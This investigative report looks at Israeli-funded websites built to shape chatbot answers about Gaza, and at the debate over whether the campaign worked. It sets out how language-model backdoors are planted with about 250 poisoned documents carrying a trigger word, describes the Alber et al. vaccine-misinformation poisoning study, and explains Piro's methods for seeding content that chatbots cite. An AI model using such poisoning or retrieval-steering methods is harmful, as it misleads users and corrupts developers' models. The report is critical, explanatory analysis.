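A tiny share of the training data might still matter if models were sensitive enough. Drop Site News argued that they are, citing the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, reported that finding in October 2025. Anthropic ran the study with two British partners, the Alan Turing Institute and the government's AI Security Institute.

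The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, up to about 260 billion tokens for the largest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred tokens picked at random. The researchers wanted to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

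The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. For this kind of attack, the study gave good evidence against many security researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack.

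The attack worked because the trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data, so another hundred billion tokens of clean text did nothing to contradict the poisoned documents. The number does not carry over to Gaza, because an article denying that there was famine there has less effect the more the rest of the world writes about the war.

A backdoor is also useless for persuasion unless someone types the trigger. Nobody asking a chatbot about Gaza will include a strange code word by accident. And the researchers put their documents directly into the training data, whereas Clock Tower X has to get its pages past a crawler and a developer's filters. (In this respect the campaign has one advantage, since filters are much more likely to discard gibberish than a readable article.)

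The same paper found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, where backdoors made models obey harmful requests instead of producing nonsense. These backdoors also relied on a trigger, and none of the experiments tested whether 250 articles could change a model's position on a disputed subject.

Alber and colleagues (2025) addressed that question more directly in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced one token in every 100,000 of a model's training data with false claims about vaccines, which took about 2,000 AI-written articles. The model's harmful output rose by 4.8% without any trigger. In their tests, poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would not have noticed the poisoning.

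The vaccine experiment supports Drop Site's concern better than the 250-document study does, because the false articles had an effect even though they competed with a large body of accurate text. But the effect was small, and the false articles made up a far larger share of the training data than Clock Tower X's are likely to have. The experiment's share was one in 100,000, which would be 31,500 of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix. If 500 Clock Tower articles survived into a mix of that size, their share would be about sixty times smaller. It isn't known whether the share or the absolute number matters more for ordinary persuasion. If the number matters more, 500 articles is not so far from the experiment's 2,000.

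### The Pravda network

In its April 2026 audit of Common Crawl, DFRLab searched the archive for the English-language site of the pro-Russian Pravda network, a much larger operation with millions of articles.

Common Crawl held 37 articles from the site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's sitemap, which lets a crawler find pages without following links from elsewhere. DFRLab also thinks Common Crawl's software had probably begun to rate the site as more valuable. The site was adding pages much faster than the crawler saved them, so the archive remained incomplete.

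DFRLab could not test whether a model had absorbed these articles. It needed a large "base" model, one not yet trained to behave like a chatbot, because that training hides much of what a model has memorised. Few companies release such models. The training data of the one DFRLab used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, ends in December 2023, before most of Pravda's output was published.

DFRLab did find signs that the model had absorbed text from other sources. It could complete, almost word for word, an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine and a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoting "The Legacy of War", a documentary about the Iraq War. Websites linked to the pro-China Glassbridge network had carried press releases of this kind as plain text that a crawler could read. The model also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from announcements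 by public relations firms connected to the network.

These results show that state-funded material can pass through a large company's filters and leave a detectable trace. The press release is especially strong evidence because hardly anyone would have discussed it outside the places that republished it. The number of copies probably mattered, though. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) showed that models are much more likely to reproduce text word for word if it occurs many times in their training data. Publicists send the same press release to many websites, but Clock Tower X appears to publish most of its articles once, on one site, so models would be less likely to reproduce them. A model could still pick up a claim that the firm repeats in different words across the network.

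DFRLab drew stronger conclusions than its tests support. It wrote that training data "has already been compromised" and that the concentration of Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects important to Russian foreign policy. But it did not compare answers from models trained with and without the articles. It also warned that models are not necessarily trained on everything in Common Crawl, and its own test recovered nothing from another heavily archived Russian operation. The predicted skew is more plausible for obscure claims that only Russian outlets report, and for languages in which models have less text to learn from.

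Pravda's forty thousand archived pages are many times the number of articles Clock Tower X had published by July 2026. DFRLab could not establish that Pravda had changed any model, and Drop Site's count is even weaker evidence that the Israeli campaign has done so.

### The experts' case

The disinformation experts who judged that the Israeli effort "is working" had access to Drop Site's chatbot tests and its training-data analysis. They can make a reasonable case about training that does not depend on the 250-document study.

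If a chatbot retrieves a propaganda site, its developer can block the site the same day. DFRLab argues that a developer who finds the same material in a finished model can only fix it by retraining the model, which is expensive. A campaign that gets its pages into the archive now may therefore benefit for years, so it would be a mistake to wait for proof of harm before objecting. This is a good argument for auditing archives early, as DFRLab recommends, though it somewhat overstates the difficulty. Developers often replace their models, and they routinely use further training to change how a finished model answers questions, although further training only helps if someone notices the problem.

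The experts can also point out that reliable news outlets are withdrawing from the data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) found that 34.2% of news outlets asked not to be crawled by OpenAI, rising to 55% among outlets with a strong record of factual reporting. It concluded that such blocking "may skew training datasets toward low-quality or polarized content". The New York Times, which has published a great deal about the war in Gaza, has pressed Common Crawl to remove its articles from the archive, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Propagandists have every reason to let crawlers in, so as careful news organisations withdraw, each Clock Tower article makes up a slightly larger part of what remains.

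That trend is real, but it would have to be extreme before a few hundred articles mattered on a subject as heavily covered as the war. Some publishers that block crawlers also sell their archives to AI companies, so their reporting can reach a model anyway. Other outlets, Wikipedia and social media repeat much of what the blocked outlets report.

The experts' case is strongest on narrow subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's training data has a million pages about the conduct of the war and 20 about whether American farms benefit from Israeli irrigation research. Five hundred Clock Tower articles would make up 0.05% of the pages on the war, while five articles on irrigation would make up a fifth of the pages on that subject. Clock Tower X wrote about many subjects that attract little other writing, such as the benefits of particular forms of cooperation between Israel and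 the United States. A model could plausibly learn a favorable view of these from the sites, and users would have little reason to question it. Drop Site's headline, however, is about how chatbots talk about Gaza, and so much else has been written about Gaza that the same reasoning suggests the sites would have little influence there.

Drop Site's evidence supports the claim that Clock Tower pages had become available to developers who use Common Crawl. Expertise in disinformation helps people recognise a coordinated network and work out its purpose, but it doesn't let them infer from an archive count how much a model has learned. To say that the campaign was working through training, the experts would have needed evidence from a model.

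Some developers of open models, including the makers of Olmo 3, publish their training data, so researchers can search it for the Clock Tower sites and see which articles remained after filtering. They could then train two copies of a small model, one with those articles and one without, and compare their answers to the same questions. Only the companies that built ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could run this comparison for those models.

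## Late July and August 2026: how the report spread and what people disputed

Within two days of Drop Site News's report on 28 July 2026, other outlets had retold it in English, Spanish and Bengali. Croatian, Portuguese and Turkish versions followed by mid-August. Several of these retellings misreported what the money was for or how secret the campaign was. The boldest claim, that the campaign was working, came from Drop Site's original report.

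### How the story changed

The Quincy Institute, whose magazine had broken the story of the contract in 2025, posted the opening of the report on its website the same day. By the next morning, Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency had an English version, which the Lebanese site Libnanews relayed in *Israel spent $46.5 million on a covert digital influence campaign to shape* (2026). Middle East Monitor published *Israel pays millions to ‘poison’ AI chatbots with Gaza propaganda, report finds* (2026) about three hours later. RT en Español, the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service, published *Israel gasta millones en una campaña para moldear respuestas de la IA* (2026) that afternoon.

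The American news program Democracy Now! included the story in its headlines on 30 July. In Croatia, tportal published *Mogu li države ‘otrovati’ umjetnu inteligenciju?* (2026) on 6 August, and Dnevni avaz ran a summary in Bosnia. Correio do Brasil published a Portuguese version on 14 August. The Turkish Islamist newspaper Yeni Akit followed with *Netanyahu "yeni savaş cephesi" demişti* (2026) on 16 August.

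The table compares the original with five of the retellings.

| Version | What the $46.5 million was for | Secrecy | Effect on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop Site News | A contract that included the websites | "Quietly", but quotes the notice on the sites | "It's working", according to experts |
| Anadolu, via Libnanews | Influencing chatbots | "Covert" | An aim |
| RT en Español | Influencing chatbots | Mentions the notice | Slanted answers more likely, according to experts |
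| Democracy Now! | Influencing chatbots | "Quietly", with no mention of the notice | One example |
| tportal | Influencing chatbots | An operation "uncovered" | An aim |
| Yeni Akit | A contract that included the websites | "Insidious" | An aim |

"Covert" is the most misleading of these changes, because a covert campaign hides its sponsor. Israel has run such campaigns. In 2009 its Foreign Ministry hired people to post on social media in foreign languages, and an official said they did not have to identify themselves, according to Michigan Public (2024), an American public radio station. Clock Tower X, by contrast, registered with the Justice Department, filed its contract and put Israel's name at the bottom of its sites. Even Drop Site's "quietly" is an exaggeration, since Parscale's team had discussed the project with Axios in April. "Disguised" would be fairer, given the sites' invented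 names.

Democracy Now! reported that Israel had awarded the $46.5 million "for the project" of influencing chatbots, but the contract also covered text messages, polling and advertising. The mistake may have come from an ambiguous sentence in Drop Site, which wrote that Parscale's firm created the websites "as part of a $46.5 million contract" with Israel "to try and influence" chatbots. The last phrase could describe the purpose of the websites, which is correct, or of the whole contract. Yeni Akit, despite its hostile language, correctly wrote that Clock Tower X had built the sites under the contract.

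The Croatian news site tportal reported that Israel had "allegedly" financed a $46.5 million operation to influence chatbots. The word "allegedly" casts doubt on Israel's funding, which is the best-documented part of the story, but the actual error is the claim that all the money went to influencing chatbots.

Most of the retellings in the table were more careful than Drop Site about whether the campaign had worked. Democracy Now! left out the experts' verdict but ended by saying that Perplexity had answered with one word, "Yes," and listed the Israeli-funded site first, so a listener could easily assume that the site had produced the answer. In Bangladesh, Daily Naya Diganta went further than Drop Site, describing a $40 million mission of "AI brainwashing" and telling readers that false and biased information had easily entered the language models. Drop Site had found the pages in an archive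 that developers use, which doesn't show that the information entered the models.

Some retellings were also more accurate than Drop Site's headline, which said Israel was paying to "train" chatbots. Democracy Now! wrote "influence", and Anadolu wrote "shape". In August the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, writing about a different Israeli-funded site, described attempts to influence "the information sources that AI systems use". That wording fits retrieval, the route for which there was direct evidence.

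Later versions of the story added new confusion. Correio do Brasil called FactSignal "FastSignal.org". In October, YAC News wrote carefully in its headline that the contract "included a plan" to manipulate AI answers. But in its summary, it combined Clock Tower X with the separate Hanover Institute project and reported that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT had cited "the material", without making clear which chatbot had cited which campaign.

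### The OECD entry

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor that collects news reports of harm involving AI. It sorts them into incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, and hazards, in which one plausibly could. On 29 July the monitor classed the campaign as an incident in an entry titled *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*.

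The OECD labels both the summary and the reasons for the classification "[AI generated]". According to the summary, the campaign "aimed to manipulate AI outputs", but the reasons describe chatbots' outputs as "directly affected by the campaign". The classification depends on this second claim. Nobody had compared chatbots' answers with and without the sites, so "hazard" would have fitted the evidence better.

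The monitor had made a different mistake seven months earlier. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Israel Uses AI and Algorithms for Propaganda to Suppress Gaza Criticism* (2025) states that Israel hired Clock Tower X to "deploy AI systems, including large language models", to produce and spread propaganda, but the chatbot clause was about publishing websites to influence such models. The summary also describes a worldwide effort to suppress criticism, although the contract was for a campaign in the United States.

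The OECD asks readers not to report this material as its official view or that of its member countries, but a chatbot could easily miss that request. Few other pages address whether the Israeli campaign worked, so a chatbot asked about it might retrieve the entry, give it weight because of the OECD's name, and repeat that the outputs had been affected.

### Parscale's defence

Parscale made his fullest defence to the Washington Examiner in March 2026. He argued that the work was public and legal, was consistent with American policy, and corrected false claims. He said this four months before Drop Site published its chatbot tests and archive count, so he was not responding to either.

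Israel and its advertising agency said even less in public. The Israeli Embassy, Convergence Media, Salem and OpenAI did not answer the Washington Examiner, and Google declined to comment. In April a representative of Israel's Foreign Ministry did not respond to Axios. Parscale had not replied to The New Arab in September 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and Havas did not answer the centre's questions that autumn. After the July report, neither Democracy Now! nor RT en Español carried a response from Israel, Havas or Clock Tower X.

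Parscale's best argument is that his firm disclosed its work. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner, and the newspaper acknowledged that he had been more open than many foreign agents. Journalists could trace the contract, the payments and the articles largely because his firm had filed them. But the filings mainly help people who already suspect something and know where to look, which few chatbot users do.

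The legal argument is sound but limited. None of the critics quoted in these reports accused Clock Tower X of breaking the law, and most of the criticism is about whether the practice is legitimate. Registration also does not mean the government approves of what an agent publishes.

Parscale also denied that this was a "foreign influence campaign", which is hard to accept. A foreign government paid his firm to change Americans' attitudes, and the contract measured success by "sentiment movement". He said the facts on the sites were "fully aligned with longstanding U.S. policy". A campaign can support current policy and still be foreign, and people are entitled to question a policy without another government paying to strengthen one side. Allyvia has also departed from that policy by arguing for an end to the military aid that the United States has given Israel for decades.

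Parscale's last defence is that false claims about Israel and Iran need correcting. According to Axios, he believed that chatbots were drawing mostly on anti-Israel information. If he was right, doing nothing would have left their answers lopsided. Al Jazeera was among the most common sources in the FDD test, which gives this view some support. But heavily critical sources can also reflect what happened in the war. Showing that chatbots are biased would require finding errors in their answers, not just counting unfriendly sources. Some Clock Tower articles also went well beyond correcting false claims, such as the one linking most of Gaza's journalists to terrorist groups.

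Scott Stouffer of Market Brew gave a milder account, saying that the work only makes facts eligible for retrieval. By that account, it is similar to improving a library's catalogue. But Israel's contract called for "GPT framing results", so either Clock Tower X was delivering less than the contract required, or Stouffer was describing only the technical part of the job.

### What the critics objected to

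Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity". He described a "massive lobbying blitz" that combined direct contact with Congress, propaganda aimed at the public and secretive payments to influencers. He said he had never heard of any foreign or domestic lobbying interest manipulating search results.

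That last claim is the weakest part of his criticism. Companies have paid to climb search rankings for decades, and the pro-Russian Pravda network had apparently tried to influence chatbots before Clock Tower X existed. Holman may still be right in a narrow sense, since few lobbyists have put such work in a public contract. His point about combining these methods is stronger. An American might read an influencer's post, receive a text message from a "peace" group and then check the claim with a chatbot that cites Allyvia. The three would look like separate sources, although Israel had paid for all of them.

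+972 Magazine's *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (2026) better explains what is new. It compares the work to ordinary search optimisation, but notes that people now go to chatbots for a finished answer and often treat it as fact. A search engine lists competing sites, so users can skip an unfamiliar one, whereas a chatbot chooses among the sites and restates what it finds in a neutral voice. The publisher may use the same techniques in both cases, but chatbot users have less chance to notice where the information came from.

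How much this matters depends on whether the chatbot tells readers who funded its source. An answer that reads "according to Allyvia, a site funded by Israel" would give readers more warning than most search results do, but they would get no warning if the chatbot stated the same claim as plain fact.

### Would accurate sources make it acceptable?

If every Clock Tower article were accurate, the accusation of spreading falsehoods would be wrong. That would be an improvement, since a chatbot would at least be repeating true statements.

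Accurate articles can still mislead by omission. A fact-checker would find no error in an article on military cooperation that gave the exact number of American jobs that Israeli orders support, linked to official figures, and omitted the cost of the aid that pays for those orders. +972 found a similar pattern at the Hanover Institute, whose articles cited the World Bank, United Nations agencies and human rights groups but consistently undermined criticism of Israel.

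A carefully written Clock Tower article might also pass Martinez's test for honest optimisation, since it would be truthful and name its sponsor. But the test applies to one page at a time, so it doesn't cover how the sites cite one another as if they were independent.

Israel could have published the same articles on its Foreign Ministry's website, where the address would show readers, and any chatbot that cited it, who was responsible. Governments do this all the time, and few people object. The invented brands are hard to justify if the aim was only to make accurate information available, and make more sense if it was to reach readers, or software, that would give less weight to a ministry.

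### Do others do the same?

Axios reported that countries, corporations and other powerful interests were spending heavily to influence chatbots. In late August, Ynet's Hebrew edition drew a parallel with a Russian operation that OpenAI had just exposed. The operation had invented a research institute, supposedly based in Israel, and made it look like a real academic body. Coverage that treats Israel's campaign as unique is therefore unfair to Israel.

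The comparison helps Israel less as a justification. Russia's fake institute is deceptive, so resembling it is no defence. Commercial optimisation is easier to defend because people expect a mattress company to praise its own mattresses, and the company's name is usually on the page. The stakes are also higher in a war than in selling mattresses, both for the country fighting it and for the people asking about it.

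The practice would also do more harm as it became more common. If every government in a conflict built ten websites, a chatbot's answer to a narrow question could depend on which side had published the most. Each government could then truthfully say that it was only responding to the others.

### Was it worth the money?

Drop Site said in its headline that the campaign was working, but on 27 August the Hebrew edition of the Israeli news site Ynet said in a headline that Israel's effort to influence ChatGPT had failed. Ynet reported that official sources admitted Israel had spent millions and that the results were far from impressive. Its article was mainly about the Hanover Institute, which was only weeks old, so its verdict applies less directly to Clock Tower X.

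Axios cited a Pew survey in which 60% of Americans had an unfavorable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. That is a poor result for a campaign meant to improve Israel's image, but the survey did not measure the effect of the chatbot work.

Some critics describe the campaign as both dangerous and useless. A government's attempt to mislead people may deserve criticism even if it fails. But without evidence of whether chatbots' answers changed, critics can't show that millions of Americans are already getting manipulated answers, and an Israeli official who calls the money wasted can't show that it was.

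## August 2026: the Hanover Institute, a second Israeli-funded site

On 14 August 2026 Politico reported on the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that resembled an American think tank and published long, unsigned reports about Israel. Piro, a New York media company, distributed the reports for the Israeli government. Havas had hired both Piro and Clock Tower X, and Eran Shayovich of the Foreign Ministry was a contact for both firms. Piro had a separate agreement worth $1 million.

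The two projects are easy to confuse, and YAC News combined them in one summary. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* (2026) quotes the clause about "GPT framing results" from a contract with "another American firm" but does not name Clock Tower X until much later, so a hurried reader could attribute the clause to Piro. +972 distinguishes between the two firms. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, has a separate entry for Hanover, *Incident 1659*.

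### The two work orders

Daniel Rosenberg, a producer of the Spike Lee film *Inside Man*, and Timothy Piper run Piro and each own half of it. Piro's *Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 June, says the firm would use websites and short videos to reach the general public in English, but does not name any websites.

Havas issued Piro's first work order, a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", on 30 April. The price list is attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), the form on which Piro disclosed its client. The largest item is $400,000 for making videos, including crews, performers and locations. Another $190,000 is for audience research, planning and scripts, $100,000 for measuring the results, and the remaining $210,000 for creative direction and advice on distribution. The order mentions neither chatbots nor the Hanover Institute.

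The second order, dated 20 July, is for a $100,000 "Fact-Based Content Initiative", payable in two monthly instalments. According to The Jerusalem Post, Piro was to produce "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel and other subjects that its client and the Foreign Ministry identified. Hanover's burst of reports began 17 days after the order. Novara Media found that records filed in August described the articles as part of the $100,000 campaign.

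Hanover therefore probably cost Israel no more than $100,000, and the $900,000 was mainly for videos. Even if all $100,000 went on the reports published by 14 August, they cost only about $800 each. The filings do not rule out a larger figure, because some of the research and planning in the first order could have been for Hanover too.

Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* says that Piro "has received" $900,000, but the work orders show only what Havas agreed to pay, and The Jerusalem Post notes that the filings do not show whether it paid the full amount. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* wrongly calls the work orders invoices and dates the second to 20 June. The July date is more likely, because Piro told the Justice Department about that order on 29 July.

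### What Piro sells

Piro markets a service called "AI Story Optimization", its version of generative engine optimisation. By the firm's account, quoted by 404 Media, it first lists the places where language models find information about a client, such as Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts, reviews and news sites, and scores each by how much it shapes chatbots' answers. It then looks for subjects on which the client's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing" and adds material there.

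According to the Guardian, Piro offers to write content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility" and to place it on the client's site or on "trusted third-party properties we build". Hanover fits that last description well. A website that Piro builds for a client is not a third party, although it may look like one to a reader or a chatbot.

When Hanover's site was new, it had an llms.txt file, which tells AI systems what a website contains. The Guardian found that the file was the standard one from Res and did not describe Hanover. Res is a platform that promises to help companies "get cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude, and Gemini". Its founder, Hai Tran, had registered with the Justice Department on 22 July as a digital strategist working for Piro on the Israeli account, for a flat fee of $50,000. His registration does not mention Hanover, but the leftover file makes it likely that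 his company's software built the site.

Unlike Clock Tower X's contract, Piro's filings contain no statement that the work was meant to influence chatbots. That purpose is an inference from Piro's marketing, the Res file and the reports, which together leave little doubt.

### 124 reports in nine days

Between 6 and 14 August the site published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words, according to a Guardian count cited in *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman 2026, Ynetnews). The reports averaged about 4,500 words, and the site published 73 of them on 12 and 13 August.

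All but one of the headlines open with a question, such as "Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?" or "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The reports have tables of contents, footnotes and often graphs. They cite the World Bank, United Nations agencies, Amnesty International and the Palestinian statistics bureau, as well as the Israeli military and Foreign Ministry.

A few reports present original research. The Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) examined the wording of 36 popular videos and found contested claims in 19, most of them in line with the Palestinian account, according to Responsible Statecraft. Such a study could be especially useful for reaching chatbots, because Hanover and those who repeat its results are the only sources for this figure.

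Language models probably wrote most of the text. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 randomly chosen reports through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. GPTZero flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. 404 Media tested three reports with another detector, Pangram, which classed everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, but the pace of publication also suggests machine writing. If Piro began on the day of the second work order, it averaged about 22,000 words a day.

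### Criticism of the texts

Critics mainly object that Hanover's reports use real sources to make well-supported accusations look doubtful. None of them accused Hanover of inventing its sources, and a machine-written report can still be accurate.

The Guardian found that 20 reports answer accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court has reached a verdict. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) does the same with war crimes. It opens by stating that there have been no trials and no convictions, though it acknowledges the International Criminal Court's warrants. But courts often try war crimes years after they happen, so the lack of convictions in August 2026 is very weak evidence that no one committed them. A chatbot that quoted only the opening sentence would accurately report the lack of trials and convictions without answering whether Israel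 is committing war crimes.

Another 55 reports attribute figures for deaths or aid to "a party to the events". Although they apply this label to both Israeli and Palestinian figures, the Guardian objects that it leaves readers thinking little about Gaza can be established. That impression helps Israel more than its critics, because the critics are the ones trying to prove something.

Many reports also end by warning that discussion of their subject may feed antisemitism. They often rely on a 2022 study of comments on the Facebook pages of British, French and German news outlets. The Guardian counted 454 citations of the study across 88 reports, including some on land registration and the death toll in Gaza. Nick Cleveland-Stout, the Quincy Institute researcher, told the newspaper that "a lot of it makes no sense" on closer reading.

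404 Media compared some of the prose to "word salad". One of its examples comes from a report on starvation in Gaza, which dismisses the findings of several organisations with the words "Six documents from five bodies is a count of assertions". The wording is awkward, but it means that agreement among five organisations does not amount to a court ruling. That is true, but if the organisations gathered their evidence separately, their agreement still makes the conclusion more likely.

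The reports do not always support the Israeli government. One calls the evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents "weak and full of exceptions", although Netanyahu has promoted that explanation. Another cites a poll in which only 47% of Israeli Jews agreed that their army was the most moral in the world. These concessions could reflect honest research or an attempt to make the site look more credible to a chatbot, and the texts alone cannot show which.

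### A think tank without staff

The Guardian found no record anywhere of the Hanover Institute as a legal entity. The site lists no address or staff, and its terms of use refer to the law of the state where the institute "is established" without naming the state. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, told Responsible Statecraft that the institute was "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank".

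Rosenberg told Politico that Israel had hired his firm "to put accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and to counter misinformation. Israel's Foreign Ministry said the state does not conduct "influence operations" in the United States. But Piro stated on its registration form that its work for Israel might include communications "intended to influence the U.S. public".

The strongest part of the defence is that Hanover names its sponsor. Every page has a notice at the bottom, and according to The Jerusalem Post, the site's funding page says that the institute is government-funded and does not claim to be "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". The site says it omits researchers' names because the subject attracts harassment and because findings should be judged by their sources. Fear of harassment is a reasonable motive for anonymity, though it would matter less if a language model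 did most of the writing.

The funding page acknowledges that an earlier version denied any outside funding, and adds that this "was true when it was written". It could have been true if the project started before Israel paid for it. The study of explainer videos slightly supports this, since it is dated 26 June, almost a month before the second work order. But Havas had already hired Piro in April, and if the denial was still online when the reports began to appear in August, it was false by then.

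Hanover also says its funder does not choose topics, review drafts or approve conclusions, according to AIthropology Lab (2026), a website that comments on AI and society. The claim about topics is hard to reconcile with the second work order, which lets the client and the Foreign Ministry identify subjects for Piro to cover.

### Did chatbots cite it?

Accounts differ on who first tested whether chatbots used the site. Novara Media attributes the tests to Piro, which would make them a company's claims about its own product. Calcalist attributes them to Politico. The Jerusalem Post credits Politico with the finding and calls the tests neutral. Politico is the more likely tester, because all three outlets were summarising the same Politico article and only Novara Media names Piro.

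| Tester | What the tester asked about | Chatbots that cited Hanover | Chatbots that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | ChatGPT, Perplexity | None reported |
| The Jerusalem Post | Whether the Israeli army is the most moral | Perplexity | Claude, Gemini, Grok |
| Novara Media | Similar subjects | None | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity |
| The Guardian | New research by the Hanover Institute | ChatGPT | None reported |

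The Guardian's test differs from the other three because its question named the site. Those three could all be accurate despite their different results, because ChatGPT's search results vary between attempts and the published accounts do not say how many attempts anyone made. The Jerusalem Post's question was almost identical to the title of a Hanover report, "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?", which may explain why Perplexity relied on the site so heavily. Novara Media's questions may have been less similar to Hanover's titles.

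The positive results must come from retrieval, because the oldest reports had been online for only eight days when Politico published its article. Like the test results for the Clock Tower sites, these results do not show whether the site changed the answers.

### Hanover and the Clock Tower sites compared

| | Clock Tower sites | Hanover Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the firm's contracts | $46.5 million | $1 million |
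| Cost of the websites | Unknown | Probably $100,000 or less |
| Output | Hundreds of articles in ten months | 124 reports in nine days |
| Format | At least eleven sites with different names and themes | One site with long, footnoted reports |
| Disclosure | Notice at the bottom of the page | Notice at the bottom of the page, and later a funding page |
| Chatbots in the contract | Yes | No |
| Chatbots seen citing the material | Perplexity, Copilot | ChatGPT, Perplexity |
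| Pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 index | 294, from seven sites | None |

Chatbots cited Hanover within about a week of its first reports, while the first documented citations of the Clock Tower sites came after nine months. Chatbots may have cited the Clock Tower sites earlier without anyone noticing, so the difference does not prove that Piro's method was better. Still, Hanover's example suggests that a site can get cited quickly, and if $100,000 is enough, many companies and political groups could afford to do the same.

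Perplexity is the only chatbot that testers found citing both projects. In the published tests, Claude and Gemini cited neither project unless a question named a site.

The Common Crawl figures come from the Guardian, which explains that Hanover's reports went online after the July crawl had closed. The 294 entries for the Clock Tower sites made up roughly one page in seven million, if the July archive was about as large as June's.

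Cleveland-Stout told the Guardian that both projects were influencing chatbots but were "not changing the polls". The tests support the claim about chatbots only if being cited counts as influence.

### After the exposure

Press coverage soon affected how at least one chatbot presented the site. When the Guardian asked ChatGPT for new Hanover research, the chatbot linked to four reports but also warned of "significant controversy over who funds it and why it exists" and linked to the Quincy Institute's reporting.

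Someone also replaced the Res file with one written for Hanover, and the name Res disappeared from the site. The Guardian reported on 26 August that Hanover had published nothing since the first news coverage, but 404 Media described the site as still adding about a dozen articles every few days. The Guardian's account is more reliable on this point because it is based on a dated count of every report.

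Piro continued its work for Israel. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 16 filings of material from the firm on 23 August and five more between 26 August and 4 September. The list does not show whether these were new reports, videos or copies of reports already online. The 23 August batch may have come from a backlog, since Piro's filings were numbered only up to 38 by 14 August, when the site already had 124 reports.

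## August to December 2026: what later tests show

No outlet or research group appears to have published a new test of the Clock Tower sites between Drop Site News's report of 28 July 2026 and early December. YAC News's October review of the campaign still relied on the July answer in which Perplexity listed Allyvia first. The Guardian's August count of Clock Tower pages in the Common Crawl archive did not measure chatbots' answers, and the journalists who tested chatbots that month asked about the Hanover Institute.

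So no public evidence shows whether Perplexity and Copilot still cite the sites, or whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have started to. The closest evidence comes from tests of other sites, including government-run sites and sites run by partisan groups hoping to influence the American midterm elections in November.

### How the exposé could change a new test

Drop Site's test can no longer be repeated under the same conditions, because other outlets have published its question about the benefits of military cooperation with Israel. A chatbot that searches for those words may now find an article about the test. It might then warn the user about Allyvia, as ChatGPT did about Hanover in August, or cite the article and leave Allyvia out. Neither result would show that Drop Site was wrong in July.

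AI companies also change their products after journalists contact them. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), AI summaries in Microsoft's Bing often failed to correct false stories. After NPR shared the failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google said some of its answers had changed too. Repeating the same questions would make both products look better, even if they still failed on similar ones.

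The Washington Post measured a change of this kind in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026). The newspaper and a data firm asked chatbots from six companies for a voter's guide, using an address in each of about 3,100 counties. ChatGPT's top source in September was the Ballot Brief, a site that a former Google employee had built with AI agents. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers, and Copilot in 75%. After the newspaper showed OpenAI the results, ChatGPT's rate fell to 4% in a second round.

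OpenAI told the Post that it acts on problems people report, so it probably intervened. But ChatGPT may also have cited the Ballot Brief less partly because it gained access to a better source. Ballotpedia, a long-established election reference site, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings, and it lifted the block at about the same time. Claude, by contrast, relied on voter guides from non-profits at first but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round. Anthropic did not explain why.

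Citations of the Clock Tower sites could also have risen since July. News coverage may have made the sites easier for search systems to find, partly by linking to them.

A useful retest would therefore need to use unpublished questions and also track similar sites that journalists had not exposed. If citations of the Clock Tower sites fell but citations of the others did not, the exposé would be a likely cause.

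Reports about the campaign could also eventually affect training. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and colleagues. They found that adding fact-checks to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers on the same subjects. Dozens of articles now describe the Clock Tower sites as Israeli-funded. A future model could learn this from those articles even if a developer's filters removed the notices from the sites' own pages.

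### Partisan sites in the midterm elections

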